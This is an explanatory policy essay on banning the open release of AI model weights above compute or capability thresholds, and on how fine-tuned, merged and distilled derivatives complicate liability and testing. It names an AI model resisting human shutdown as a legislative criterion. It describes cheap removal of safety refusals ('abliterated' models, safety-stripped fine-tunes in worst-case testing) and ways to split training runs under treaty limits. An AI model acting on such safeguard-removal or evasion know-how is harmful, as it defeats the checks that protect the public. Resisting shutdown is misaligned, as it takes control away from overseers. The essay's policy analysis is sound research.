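# Fine-tuned, merged and distilled AI models under a ban on open release above a threshold

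## How a lawfully released model can end up above the line

An AI model's weights are the learned numbers, often billions of them, that make up the trained model. Anyone who has them can run the model on their own machines and change it. Many companies keep their weights private and sell access through a website or an app. Open release means publishing the weights so that anyone can download them.

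Draft treaties and laws would forbid the open release of models above a threshold, defined by either the computation used in training or what the finished model can do. But much of the appeal of a published model is that people can modify it, and a modification can push the model over the threshold after its developer has lawfully released it. A ban that simply prohibits open release above the threshold gives little guidance on who has then broken the law.

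### Why nobody can recall a published model

A developer that releases a model openly gives up the ability to switch it off. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, that it needed an export licence to provide two of them to any foreign person. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, recounts that Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all its customers worldwide. The developer of an open model can delete its own copy from the internet, but the copies on other people's disks go on working. The model's licence may limit what users can do with the weights, as Shivam (2026) notes in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, but it is enforced through the courts and cannot disable the files.

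Modified copies are even harder to find. A November 2026 report by the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) and the House select committee on China compared Chinese models in the American economy with the Huawei network equipment that Congress once paid to remove. An inspector can find a radio on a tower, but anyone can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from. The committees' chairmen were arguing for restrictions, but according to PPC Land (2026), the companies that signed a July 2026 industry letter defending open weights also accepted that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse.

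### Compute thresholds and capability thresholds

A compute threshold is based on the amount of arithmetic used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US House of Representatives, covers only developers who train models above 10^26 operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A developer can estimate the number of operations before training starts from the number of chips, their speed and the planned length of the run, but cannot tell from it whether the finished model will be dangerous.

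A capability threshold is based on what the model can do. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would bar the release of superintelligence. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the bill's criteria for superintelligence include the ability to get into secured systems without authorisation and the ability to keep running when a human tries to shut it down. Criteria like these are much closer to what legislators fear. But someone has to test the finished model, and the result may depend on how hard the tester tries.

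In a draft of October 2026 on technology exports, China's commerce and science ministries used both kinds of threshold and added one for size. The draft covers a model if it took at least 10^26 operations to train, if it has at least two trillion parameters (the individual numbers among the weights), or if it ranks in the global top ten on measures such as performance or usage. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) finds a weakness in each test. Many Chinese models use only a small part of their weights for any one task, so a count of operations makes them look weaker than they are. A laboratory can choose a parameter count just under two trillion, and ranking bodies often disagree with one another.

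Whether a model is above the line can depend on what the threshold measures. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is over a threshold of two trillion parameters. But on the estimates that ChinaTalk uses, it is under a threshold of 10^26 operations, which no Chinese model released by 20 October 2026 had reached. Under the top-ten test, a model can also drop out of the ranking because a competitor published a better one, even if its own weights haven't changed.

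### Four ways to change a published model

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, either on new examples or by reinforcement learning, in which the trainer rewards good answers. It starts from weights somebody else has already paid to train, so it usually costs a small fraction of what the original run did.

An adapter is a small file of extra weights that changes a base model (the published model it builds on) when a user loads the two together. Its maker can publish the adapter alone and leave the base model's files unchanged.

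Merging combines the weights of two or more models by arithmetic, for instance by averaging corresponding weights. It needs little or no training, so it adds almost nothing to a count of operations.

Distillation trains a student model on the outputs of a teacher model. The student may contain none of the teacher's weights. Its developer needs only the teacher's outputs, so the teacher can be a closed model. Anthropic describes distillation as much more compute-efficient than training from scratch.

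The product of any of these is a derivative. Commercial derivatives are already common enough to worry Congress. For example, Cursor, an American maker of coding software, built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*.

Derivatives can also be cheap to make. The House committees put the cost of stripping the safeguards from one very capable Chinese open model at a few thousand dollars in computing. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Hugging Face, a popular hosting platform where people upload and download model weights, lists more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated", the usual word for a model whose refusals have been removed. Removing refusals exposes a dangerous ability that was already in the weights rather than teaching the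 model something new. Whether such a derivative has crossed a capability threshold, or the base model was above it from the start, depends on how the law requires models to be tested.

### A simple ban and a simple case

Suppose a treaty contains one sentence: "No one shall publish the weights of a model above the threshold." Let the threshold be 10^26 operations.

Developer A trains a model with 9.9 × 10^25 operations, just under the line, and publishes it on 1 March. B downloads it, fine-tunes it with another 2 × 10^24 operations, and uploads the result on 1 September to a hosting platform, H. The two runs total 1.01 × 10^26 operations, which puts B's version above the line. On 1 November a government laboratory tests B's version and finds that it can break into a defended computer network unaided, which A's version could not do. B's version would therefore also be above a capability line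 drawn at that ability.

B could argue that it did not break the ban, even though it made the derivative and put it online. B performed only a fiftieth of the operations that the threshold requires, and the sentence does not say to add A's operations to B's. If B had uploaded an adapter, it could also argue that an adapter is not a model and does nothing until a user loads it with A's weights, which are lawfully public. Under a capability threshold, B could also argue that it never tested the derivative for network attacks and did not know the derivative was capable of them.

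A supplied about 98 per cent of the computation, but its model was below the line on 1 March and A has done nothing since. If the ban applies to A, the lawfulness of every open release depends on what strangers later do to the model, and A cannot remedy a breach because it cannot recall the weights. If the ban never applies to A, a developer can stop just under the line, publish, and leave the last two per cent to somebody else, possibly an associate.

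The last of the three is H, whose servers the public downloads the file from. In ordinary English, an author and the firm that prints the book both "publish" it, so the word could cover B, H or both. H did no training and may know nothing about the file beyond B's description of it. But only H can stop further downloads from its servers.

The date of the breach is just as unclear. If B broke the ban by uploading on 1 September, that was two months before anybody had shown what the model could do. If the breach starts with the laboratory's finding on 1 November, everyone who downloaded the file in between did so while it was lawfully online. If publication continues for as long as the file is available, H is in breach every day until it takes the file down, and perhaps B is too. A state could then put A in breach by lowering the threshold, if A's own model is still online.

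A sensible judge would probably start with B and work out the rest from there. That may be good enough for a national statute, where one supreme court eventually settles the meaning, but it is much less reassuring in a treaty, because A, B and H may be in three different countries. If the courts in A's country hold only uploaders liable, those in B's only platforms, and those in H's only original developers, all three could go free even though every one of those countries has ratified the ban.

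### The dispute over open weights in 2026

No treaty restricting open release is in force at the end of 2026. In the United States, President Trump's June 2026 executive order on advanced AI set up a voluntary scheme to give the government early access to new models and expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing, as MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports.

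The argument became heated in July 2026, after the release of Kimi K3. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that the model approached the performance of the best American systems at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration weighed action that included sanctions on Chinese laboratories accused of distilling American models. PPC Land, relaying earlier reporting by Axios, lists several previous plans from parts of the administration, including an executive order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. In the case above, that order would have put the burden on H. Officials who worried about stifling innovation stopped all of these plans.

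A letter defending open weights appeared on 24 July and eventually had 77 signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face. They argued that open weights let startups and universities build on advanced models without training their own, and that defenders against cyberattacks need tools as good as the attackers'. They admitted the risks but called prohibition the wrong remedy. Google and OpenAI signed after first abstaining. OpenAI's signature is a little surprising, since earlier that month Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* had described the two companies as aligned in warning Washington about powerful open models. Critics such as the White House adviser David Sacks saw in those warnings a danger of regulatory capture, in which rules protect the largest companies from competition.

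Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weights models, and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He wanted mandatory safety testing before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, along with chip controls and action against industrial-scale distillation. He disagreed with the signatories about whether wide access favours defenders. He argued that in biology, a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while a defence takes years to roll out even in the best case.

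Replacing the ban with mandatory testing does not solve the drafter's problem. A mandatory test achieves little unless somebody can stop the release of a model that fails it, and a test with that power behind it is a capability threshold. Anthropic has since circulated a draft federal bill with such a power, which the government could use only by persuading a federal judge that the model poses a near-term risk of mass casualties or of more than a billion dollars in damage. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the framework behind the draft would cover only developers of very large models whose annual income from AI exceeds $500 million or whose annual spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion. B is outside that framework unless it is a very large company.

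Congress has other proposals before it. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September that Senate negotiators wanted a federal power to block unsafe models. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, but if each training run counts separately, the bill covers neither A nor B, because neither has trained anything above 10^26 operations. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, is more relevant. It would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to a covered model before its first release and again before deploying it after "substantial modifications". That phrase fits a company updating its own product, but it is less clear that it fits B, who has never dealt with A.

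Some bills restrict models by country of origin instead of by power. Gottheimer's China FIREWALL Act would keep Chinese open-weight models off government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the FRONTIER Act's Democratic co-author is rewriting it, possibly without her Republican partner. Industry is still lobbying for open weights. The Business Software Alliance asked lawmakers on 2 December to preserve access to them, according to *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026).

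China's draft export rules are the closest thing to a release threshold that any major government is proposing. Exporters would need a licence for the weights and core technology of a model above any of the three thresholds. Comments closed on 15 November, and on 3 December the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer still described the rules as a proposal in *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), though a temporary duty to register exports already applies. The licence may be a formality for open release, because the commerce ministry promises automatic licensing for open-source development. Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* explains this as permission to go ahead upon registration.

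Even so, developers seem to have become more careful. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, report that Alibaba unveiled its latest flagship Qwen model without releasing the weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive cyber abilities of recent models. The draft ban may not be the whole reason, since American companies had been restricting their most cyber-capable systems for months.

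The Chinese ministry has also said that the controls don't cover technology already made public through open-source release. That exempts Kimi K3, whose weights have been published. If B fine-tuned K3 in Shanghai and uploaded the result to a platform abroad, it could argue that nearly everything it exported was already public. The ministry could reply that these particular weights had never been published.

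## Counting training compute across a model and its derivative

B's best argument in the case above was that nothing in the treaty required anyone to add A's operations to B's. A drafter who uses a compute threshold has to settle that point, and existing laws and drafts handle it quite differently. None of the five rules in this section bans open release as such, but each required a decision about how much extra training turns somebody else's model into a new one.

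### Estimating the compute of a training run

For most large language models, a short formula gives a reasonable estimate of training compute:

C ≈ 6ND

Training compute can be estimated as C ≈ 6ND, where C is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (the fragments of words that a language model reads) used in training. Running one token through the model takes roughly two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust each parameter afterwards takes roughly four more, for a total of six.

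The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how the Commission interprets the EU's AI Act, recommend this formula for some "dense" models (models that use all their parameters on every token). In one of the worked examples, a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens takes about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP to train. For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, N should count only those parameters.

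The hardware estimate mentioned earlier, based on chips, speed and running time, must also account for the share of peak speed the run achieved. In another of the Commission's examples, 370,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips at half their peak speed comes to about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

Fine-tuning follows the same formula. If it doesn't change the model's size, N is the same in both runs, so the ratio of compute is the ratio of tokens. Suppose A trains a base model with 100 billion parameters on about 13.3 trillion tokens, using 8 × 10^24 FLOP. B fine-tunes it on another 4.2 trillion tokens, using 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, or 31 per cent of the original. Together they have used 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, just over a hypothetical release threshold of 10^25, which is also the level above which the AI Act presumes that a model is among the most capable. B's fine-tune is much bigger than the one in the previous section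 and would keep 1,000 H100s busy for about two months at half speed.

Compute for reinforcement learning is harder to count because the model has to generate answers before the trainer can reward them. Suppose a developer generates 100 answers of equal length and trains on the best ten. Generation takes two operations per parameter for each token of all 100 answers, and training takes six for each token of the ten, so the ratio of generation to training compute is 200 to 60. Counting only the training would leave out more than three quarters of the total. For the AI Act's 10^25 threshold, the European Commission would include all 100 answers if they are not publicly accessible. It leaves out safety tests, failed experiments and publicly accessible synthetic data.

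### Incremental, relative and cumulative counts

An incremental count covers only the new training. In the example, B has used 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, a quarter of the threshold. A relative count compares the new training with the base model's. B's new training is 31 per cent of the base model's, so whether it exceeds the limit depends on the fraction set in the law. A cumulative count adds up the training of the derivative and all its ancestors, counting each run once, which puts B's model five per cent above the threshold.

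The counting method also determines what B needs to find out. For an incremental count, B needs only its own records. A relative count also requires A's figure, and a cumulative count requires one for every ancestor, which would be hard to get if four strangers had already modified the model B downloaded. Some dangerous abilities also take very little training to add, as the tests in the next section show.

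### MIRI's limit on modifying old models

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a full draft treaty published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. The treaty would prohibit any training run above 10^24 FLOP and any "post-training" run above 10^23 FLOP. Runs above 10^22 FLOP would need advance approval. Post-training normally means the training that follows a model's initial large run, but the draft also applies the term to any training of a model created before the treaty entered into force.

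The separate limit exists because of open release. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and many of their developers had published the weights. Scher and colleagues concede that governments cannot feasibly stop people from using those weights, but think they can prevent large modifications. This distinction is sensible because running a downloaded model takes far less hardware than retraining it at scale, and a large retraining run needs a concentration of specialised chips that inspectors can look for.

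MIRI explains its choice of thresholds in a separate post. It would rather limit capabilities, but it may be too late by the time anyone can test for them. The 10^24 limit is a little below the compute used to train some strong models of 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24, and a run of that size would cost around a million dollars. MIRI chose a low limit because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system needs, and because the compute needed for a given level of capability has been falling by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a developer two years from now could use 10^25 FLOP to match a model that takes 9 × 10^25 today. Any fixed threshold therefore allows more capable models as methods improve, however the drafter counts compute.

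B breaks MIRI's rule. If A's model predates the treaty, B's run is 25 times the limit for post-training, and an inspector can establish this without knowing A's compute. If A trained its model after the treaty took effect, A has broken the ban too, since 8 × 10^24 is eight times the limit for new models. The drawback is that the rule also forbids large, useful adaptations of old models, though the treaty's technical body could authorise exceptions for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars.

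The limit is weak because it applies to each run separately. Scher and colleagues at one point describe their thresholds as covering the total operations used to train an AI, which sounds cumulative, but the operative article refers only to a "training run" or "post-training run" above the limit. B could split its work into 28 runs of 9 × 10^22 operations and argue that each was legal. But each run would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the training facility, who could notice the pattern and refuse. B could avoid the inspectors by keeping every run just under 10^22, but it would then need 250 runs, which would take about five years on 16 H100s, the largest cluster the treaty would leave undeclared.

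### The EU's one-third rule

The AI Act gives extra duties to providers of models with "systemic risk", such as evaluating the model and reporting serious incidents. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The Act does not specify when someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the result, but the European Commission's guidelines do. Under the guidelines, a modifier becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator for this is that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

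A third of A's 8 × 10^24 is about 2.67 × 10^24, so B, at 2.5 × 10^24, stays just under.

But the same guidelines require anyone who builds on existing weights to count the compute that went into them toward the 10^25 threshold. B's model therefore totals 1.05 × 10^25 and is presumed to pose systemic risk, but it has no obvious provider. B does not qualify as the provider under the one-third test. A is the provider of the base model, but the European Commission treats later training as part of A's model only when A does it or someone does it on A's behalf. The guidelines presume that a modified version of a systemic-risk model is also a systemic-risk model, but they have no express rule for a base model that starts below the threshold.

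The Commission could get around this by arguing that one-third is only an indicator and that taking a model past 10^25 is in itself a significant change in systemic risk. It can also designate models on its own initiative. But B would have the stronger argument on the text, and could cite the Commission's *General FAQ*, which says that developers become providers only in "exceptional circumstances", specifically when they use more than a third of the original compute. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The gap matters more now than when the guidelines were published in July 2025, because the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since 2 August 2026.

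The two tests also count different kinds of compute. For a model outside the systemic-risk class, the European Commission defines training compute as the compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters. Generating answers for reinforcement learning therefore seems to count towards the 10^25 threshold but not towards the one-third threshold. A modifier who relies on reinforcement learning could use far more than a third as much compute as the original developer without reaching the one-third threshold.

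If B doesn't know A's compute and cannot estimate it, the guidelines substitute a fixed figure. For an original model with systemic risk, it is a third of 10^25. For any other general-purpose model, it is a third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22, and B's run is 75 times that. So B becomes a provider if A keeps its figures secret, but not if A publishes them. This gives modifiers a good reason to ask for the figure and stops them from gaining anything by not knowing it.

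The generous threshold is defensible for the EU's purposes. The Commission wanted to exempt most people who adapt models, and a modifier who exceeds the threshold only has to document its own changes and new training data, unless the systemic-risk duties apply. If the rule misses a modifier, the Commission can request the documentation later. A ban on open release has to miss fewer cases, because nobody can withdraw the weights after release.

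### Three American rules

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. It would also have applied to fine-tuned models, but only if the original model was already covered and the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. If someone had added 3 × 10^25 operations to an open model trained with 9.9 × 10^25, the total would have been 1.29 × 10^26, yet on the natural reading the bill would not have covered the result. The fine-tuning provision was designed to assign responsibility for models already above the threshold, not to detect models that crossed it through fine-tuning.

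The cost condition would also have exempted more runs as computing got cheaper. At MIRI's rough price of a million dollars per 10^24 FLOP, a fine-tune of 3 × 10^25 FLOP costs about $30 million. Once computing became three times cheaper, the same run would have cost about $10 million, which was the limit, and any further fall in prices would have exempted it, however capable the resulting model was.

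The US Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the Biden administration's rule on AI exports, came closer to the problem of public weights. It would have required a licence to export the weights of certain advanced closed models, but exempted models with published weights. *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a summary by the law firm Perkins Coie, puts the baseline at 10^26 operations. According to the firm, if a company downloaded an open model, trained it further and kept the result to itself, the rule covered the derivative only if the added training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 per cent of the total training operations, whichever was higher.

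If "the total" includes the added training, this is equivalent to the EU's fraction, because an addition that makes up a quarter of the finished model's compute is a third of the base model's. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* reports the same two figures, but takes the 25 per cent from the compute of the most advanced open-weight model. Suppose a company fine-tunes an open model trained with 10^26 operations when the largest open model took 4 × 10^26. The company may add about 3.3 × 10^25 operations before it needs a licence on Perkins Coie's account, and 10^26 on ArentFox Schiff's. Relative rules therefore need to identify the denominator clearly, and this matters even more in a treaty written in several languages than in a domestic regulation.

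ArentFox Schiff also describes an exemption for any model trained with fewer operations than the most advanced published one, so the effective threshold would have risen with each larger open release. This makes sense for an export control, since there is little point in guarding weights when anyone can download a larger model. In a ban on open release, it would be a serious mistake, because one illegal or foreign publication would raise the limit for everyone else.

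Companies never had to comply with the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* reports that BIS announced it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce the requirements due to take effect on 15 May 2025.

California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, sets the threshold for a "frontier model" at 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer, so a company cannot stay below the threshold by calling the last part of its training an update. But the act's duties apply to developers who have themselves used, or intend to use, that much computing power, so a developer that modifies another developer's model does not have to count the operations the other developer used to train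 it.

The EU guidelines produce a similar result. If A performs the last 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP itself, its model exceeds 10^25 FLOP and A must notify the Commission within two weeks. If B performs them, no one is clearly required to notify the Commission, though the weights could be identical. The Commission's phrase "on behalf of" would cover B if A had asked B to finish the training, but not if B had decided to do so independently.

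### Five modifiers in a row

Suppose instead that five unrelated people, rather than B, modify A's model in turn. Each downloads the previous version, adds 8 × 10^23 FLOP (10 per cent of the original training compute) and publishes the result. The running totals are 8.8, 9.6, 10.4, 11.2 and 12.0 × 10^24 FLOP. The third person's version is the first to exceed the 10^25 threshold, and the fifth is 20 per cent above it.

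The table sets every rule's main threshold to 10^25 and scales the rule's other figures in proportion, so that the results depend on how each rule counts compute and not on how high its threshold is. It leaves out the American export rule's exemption for published weights because that would exempt everyone.

| Rule, scaled to a line at 10^25 | What triggers it | B adds 2.5 × 10^24 | Five people add 8 × 10^23 each |
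|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | A post-training run above 10^24 | Caught | All missed |
| European Commission | An addition above a third of the original | Missed | All missed |
| SB 1047 | A fine-tune of at least 3 × 10^24, on a base already over the line | Missed | All missed |
| US export rule, per Perkins Coie | An addition above 2.5 × 10^24 or 25% of the total, whichever is higher | Missed | All missed |
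| SB 53 | More than 10^25 by the same developer | Missed | All missed |
| Plain cumulative count | A total above 10^25 | Caught | Caught from the third onwards |

The result for MIRI's draft depends on the scaling. At the draft's actual limit of 10^23, each of the five runs is eight times the limit, so the rule stops the first person. The draft works against a series of runs because of its low limit and its inspectors, and a government that adopted the same structure with looser numbers would lose most of that protection.

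Under the one-third rule, a series of modifications can greatly increase total training compute without anyone becoming a provider on the indicative test. If "the original model" means the version each person downloaded, the allowance compounds, and five people who each stay just under a third can more than quadruple the total, from 8 × 10^24 to about 3.4 × 10^25. If it always means A's model, they can still reach about 2.1 × 10^25. The five don't need to be conspiring. One might be adapting the model to a new language and another to legal work, with no interest in the threshold.

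A cumulative count is the only method that reliably detects when successive modifications take a model over the threshold, but it has drawbacks. The third modifier did no more than the first two, and can know that its version is over the threshold only if A and both earlier modifiers recorded their compute honestly. The count can also penalise trivial work. If A had stopped at 9.99 × 10^24 FLOP, another 10^22 would reach the threshold. By MIRI's estimate, 16 H100s can do that in about a week. Careful developers might publish models well below the threshold to leave space for their users, which would make the ban stricter in practice than the stated threshold suggests.

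A minimum size for the runs that trigger the ban would remove the worst of these cases, provided it is low and absolute. If the minimum were 10^22 FLOP, it would take about 200 runs just below that size to bring A's model from 8 × 10^24 FLOP to the threshold, but if it were ten per cent of the base model's compute, three would be enough. The small runs should still count towards the running total, even though the people who performed them have broken no rule. Otherwise the next person to make a large modification would start from a total known to be too low.

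### Why relative rules favour large bases

The European Commission defends its fraction as equal treatment, arguing that a fixed limit in FLOP would allow less new text for a large model than for a small one. This is correct, because each token has to pass through more parameters in a larger model and so takes more compute. MIRI's limit of 10^23 FLOP is enough to train A's model of 100 billion parameters on about 167 billion tokens, or a dense model ten times the size on about 17 billion.

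A release threshold, however, applies to the finished model, and the one-third rule allows a modifier to add more compute the closer the base model already is to that threshold. If the base took 10^24 FLOP to train, a modifier can add up to 3.3 × 10^23 without becoming a provider, and the result is still far below a threshold of 10^25. If the base took 9.9 × 10^24, the modifier can add up to 3.3 × 10^24, for a total of 1.32 × 10^25. A single modifier can therefore take any base above 7.5 × 10^24 over the threshold without triggering the rule.

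MIRI's fixed limit has the opposite effect. It equals ten per cent of the training compute for a base model trained with 10^24 FLOP, but one per cent for a model trained with 10^25, so it gets relatively tighter as the base model gets bigger. That probably suits a treaty meant to stop powerful models from spreading, even if it frustrates people who want to adapt large models for harmless purposes.

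### Checking the reported figures

Each of these rules starts from a number that the developer self-reports. Anyone who downloads the weights can count the parameters, the N in the 6ND estimate, but the published file contains no reliable record of D, the number of tokens used in training. To check the token count, an inspector needs the training logs, the data or the hardware records.

Suppose B reports 10^24 FLOP for its fine-tune when the true figure is 2.5 × 10^24. The real run took about 1.4 million H100-hours, and if B rented the chips, the cloud company has the invoice. To match it, B would have to claim that the chips ran at 20 per cent of peak speed instead of 50. That is possible, but inefficient enough to justify asking for the logs. The hardware method and 6ND rely on different records, so a developer who misreports compute has to falsify both consistently.

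Honest error is a bigger problem for close cases. The European Commission accepts any estimation method that is, in the provider's best judgement, accurate to within 30 per cent of the reported figure. If the true total is 1.05 × 10^25, a report of 8.1 × 10^24 is within that margin but almost 20 per cent below the threshold of 10^25. Providers must document their assumptions, and one that notifies the Commission must give its figure and method, but a provider whose estimate is below the threshold has no reason to notify. A ban could avoid this by comparing the top of the estimated range with the threshold. A developer who wanted to publish a model close to the threshold would then have to measure its compute more precisely.

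The unit of compute, the operation, also needs a definition, because chips can work in number formats of different precision and are faster in the less precise ones. The European Commission counts every operation equally. Scher and colleagues at MIRI use either the number of operations performed or the equivalent number in a standard 16-bit format, whichever is higher. A developer who trains in a more precise format could therefore be under a threshold by the Commission's method and over it by MIRI's.

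MIRI's draft has by far the strongest checks. Before any run above 10^22 FLOP, the treaty's technical body would receive an estimate of the total, along with supervised access to the code and the data. Inspectors at the facility would have to approve the run in writing, and the body could request copies of the model during training. All clusters larger than 16 H100s would have to be in declared facilities, so any secret run would be slow. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. At that rate, the same chips would reach 10^23 FLOP, the limit for modifying old models, in about ten weeks, so someone could break that limit on undeclared hardware.

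Monitoring a modifier's data centre does not verify the original developer's compute figure, which may be several years old and come from a country that never joined the treaty. The developer gains by understating its compute under a cumulative rule, because derivatives can then use more before they reach the threshold, and by overstating it under a relative rule, because every modifier may then add more. If a treaty used a cumulative count to decide whether a model was over the threshold and a relative count to decide who was responsible, as the EU does, inspectors would have to check whether the figure was too low or too high.

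## Testing whether fine-tuning has taken a model over a capability threshold

Fine-tuning can add a great deal of ability with very little compute. The Chinese company DeepSeek made R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning to an existing base model, DeepSeek-V3. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* that the model's score on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for American school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent during this training.

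The run took about 101,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, according to the cost table in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a longer version of the same paper. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* puts the base model at about 2.66 million chip-hours, so the extra training added less than four per cent. Including the further work that produced the finished R1 model, the extra training cost $294,000 at $2 per chip-hour, compared with about $5.3 million for the base model. Anyone who did the same to a downloaded model would fall far below the EU's one-third threshold.

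To catch a change like this with a capability threshold, the drafter has to decide which model to test, when, and how hard the tester must try.

### Drawing out, teaching and removing safeguards

Suppose a base model fails a biology question and a fine-tuned version of it answers correctly. The base model may already have been able to answer but rarely did so, and fine-tuning made the correct answer more likely. It may have lacked the knowledge, which fine-tuning then taught it. Or its developer may have trained it to refuse such questions, and fine-tuning only removed that safeguard.

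Regulators have reason to treat a derivative differently depending on where its dangerous ability came from. B created the danger if B's fine-tuning taught the model to do something it could not do before. But if A's base model already had the ability, A published it months ago, and a ban that begins with B's derivative comes too late.

A tester who has the base weights can roughly tell whether B removed a safeguard, drew out an existing ability or taught a new one. If a version of the base with its refusals removed answers the question, only the safeguard was stopping the base from answering. If that version fails, the tester can let it try several hundred times. A few correct answers suggest an ability that training could draw out, while no correct answers suggest that B had to teach it. The distinction between drawing out and teaching depends on how many attempts the tester allows, so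 a treaty that gives it legal weight would have to set that number.

Removing a model's safeguards can greatly change its test scores. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) fine-tuned the company's open model gpt-oss-120b before its release. They brought its refusal rate on unsafe requests close to zero while preserving its general abilities. On one set of written questions about biological threats, the released model scores zero because it always refuses. The version fine-tuned for biology scored above the human experts' baseline of about 20 per cent. Some of that gain was new skill, but Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the removal of refusals and to training with a web browser.

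If the law tests models as published, a model that refuses everything looks harmless, and whoever removes the refusals appears to have created a dangerous one. Someone might even remove them by mistake. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research in which well-meaning users weakened a model's safeguards through ordinary fine-tuning, and standard evaluations often failed to detect the change.

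It would be better to test every model with its refusals removed. A base model and its "abliterated" copies would then fall on the same side of the threshold, so the thousands of abliterated copies on Hugging Face would not need a separate rule.

### Abilities the base model already had

There is good evidence that reinforcement learning mostly draws out existing ability, at least in mathematics. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (Akgül, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) compared base models with versions that other teams had trained by reinforcement learning. At each token of the base model's answer, the study checked which token the trained version ranked highest. The two models' top choices differed at only one to four per cent of positions, mostly where the base model was uncertain. Where they differed, the trained version's choice was almost always among the base model's five most likely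 tokens, and on average it ranked about second.

To test whether those few differences mattered, researchers let the base model write and swapped in the trained version's token wherever the two disagreed. This reproduced the trained version's accuracy exactly. Swapping in random plausible tokens did not help.

They then built a much cheaper method that trains an adapter only at the uncertain positions, using 20 attempts at each of 50 mathematics problems. On Qwen2.5-32B, a base model with 32 billion parameters, it raised the average score on six benchmarks from 35.3 to 44.0 per cent for $25. Open-Reasoner-Zero, a full reinforcement-learning project on the same base, reached 43.6 per cent at an estimated cost of $103,000.

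Such training can add risk even if the base model "already knew" the answer. Suppose a solution is 1,000 tokens long and contains 20 uncertain positions, with two plausible choices at each. That makes about a million possible paths. If only a few lead to the right answer, a model that reliably finds one is far more useful than a model that does so occasionally. How much more useful depends on how many attempts an attacker can make. Akgül and colleagues cite earlier work in which base models, given enough attempts, solved more problems than their trained versions did. An attacker can make many attempts if failures take little time or money and are easy to recognise, but not if each attempt takes a month in a laboratory.

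The method of Akgül and colleagues also needs a base model that sometimes succeeds. They discarded every problem that the base model always or never solved, because the training requires both right and wrong answers. If fine-tuning for dangerous abilities has the same requirement, a tester can find those abilities in the base model before release. But all these results come from mathematics problems with checkable answers, and they may not hold for virology.

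### Abilities the base model lacked

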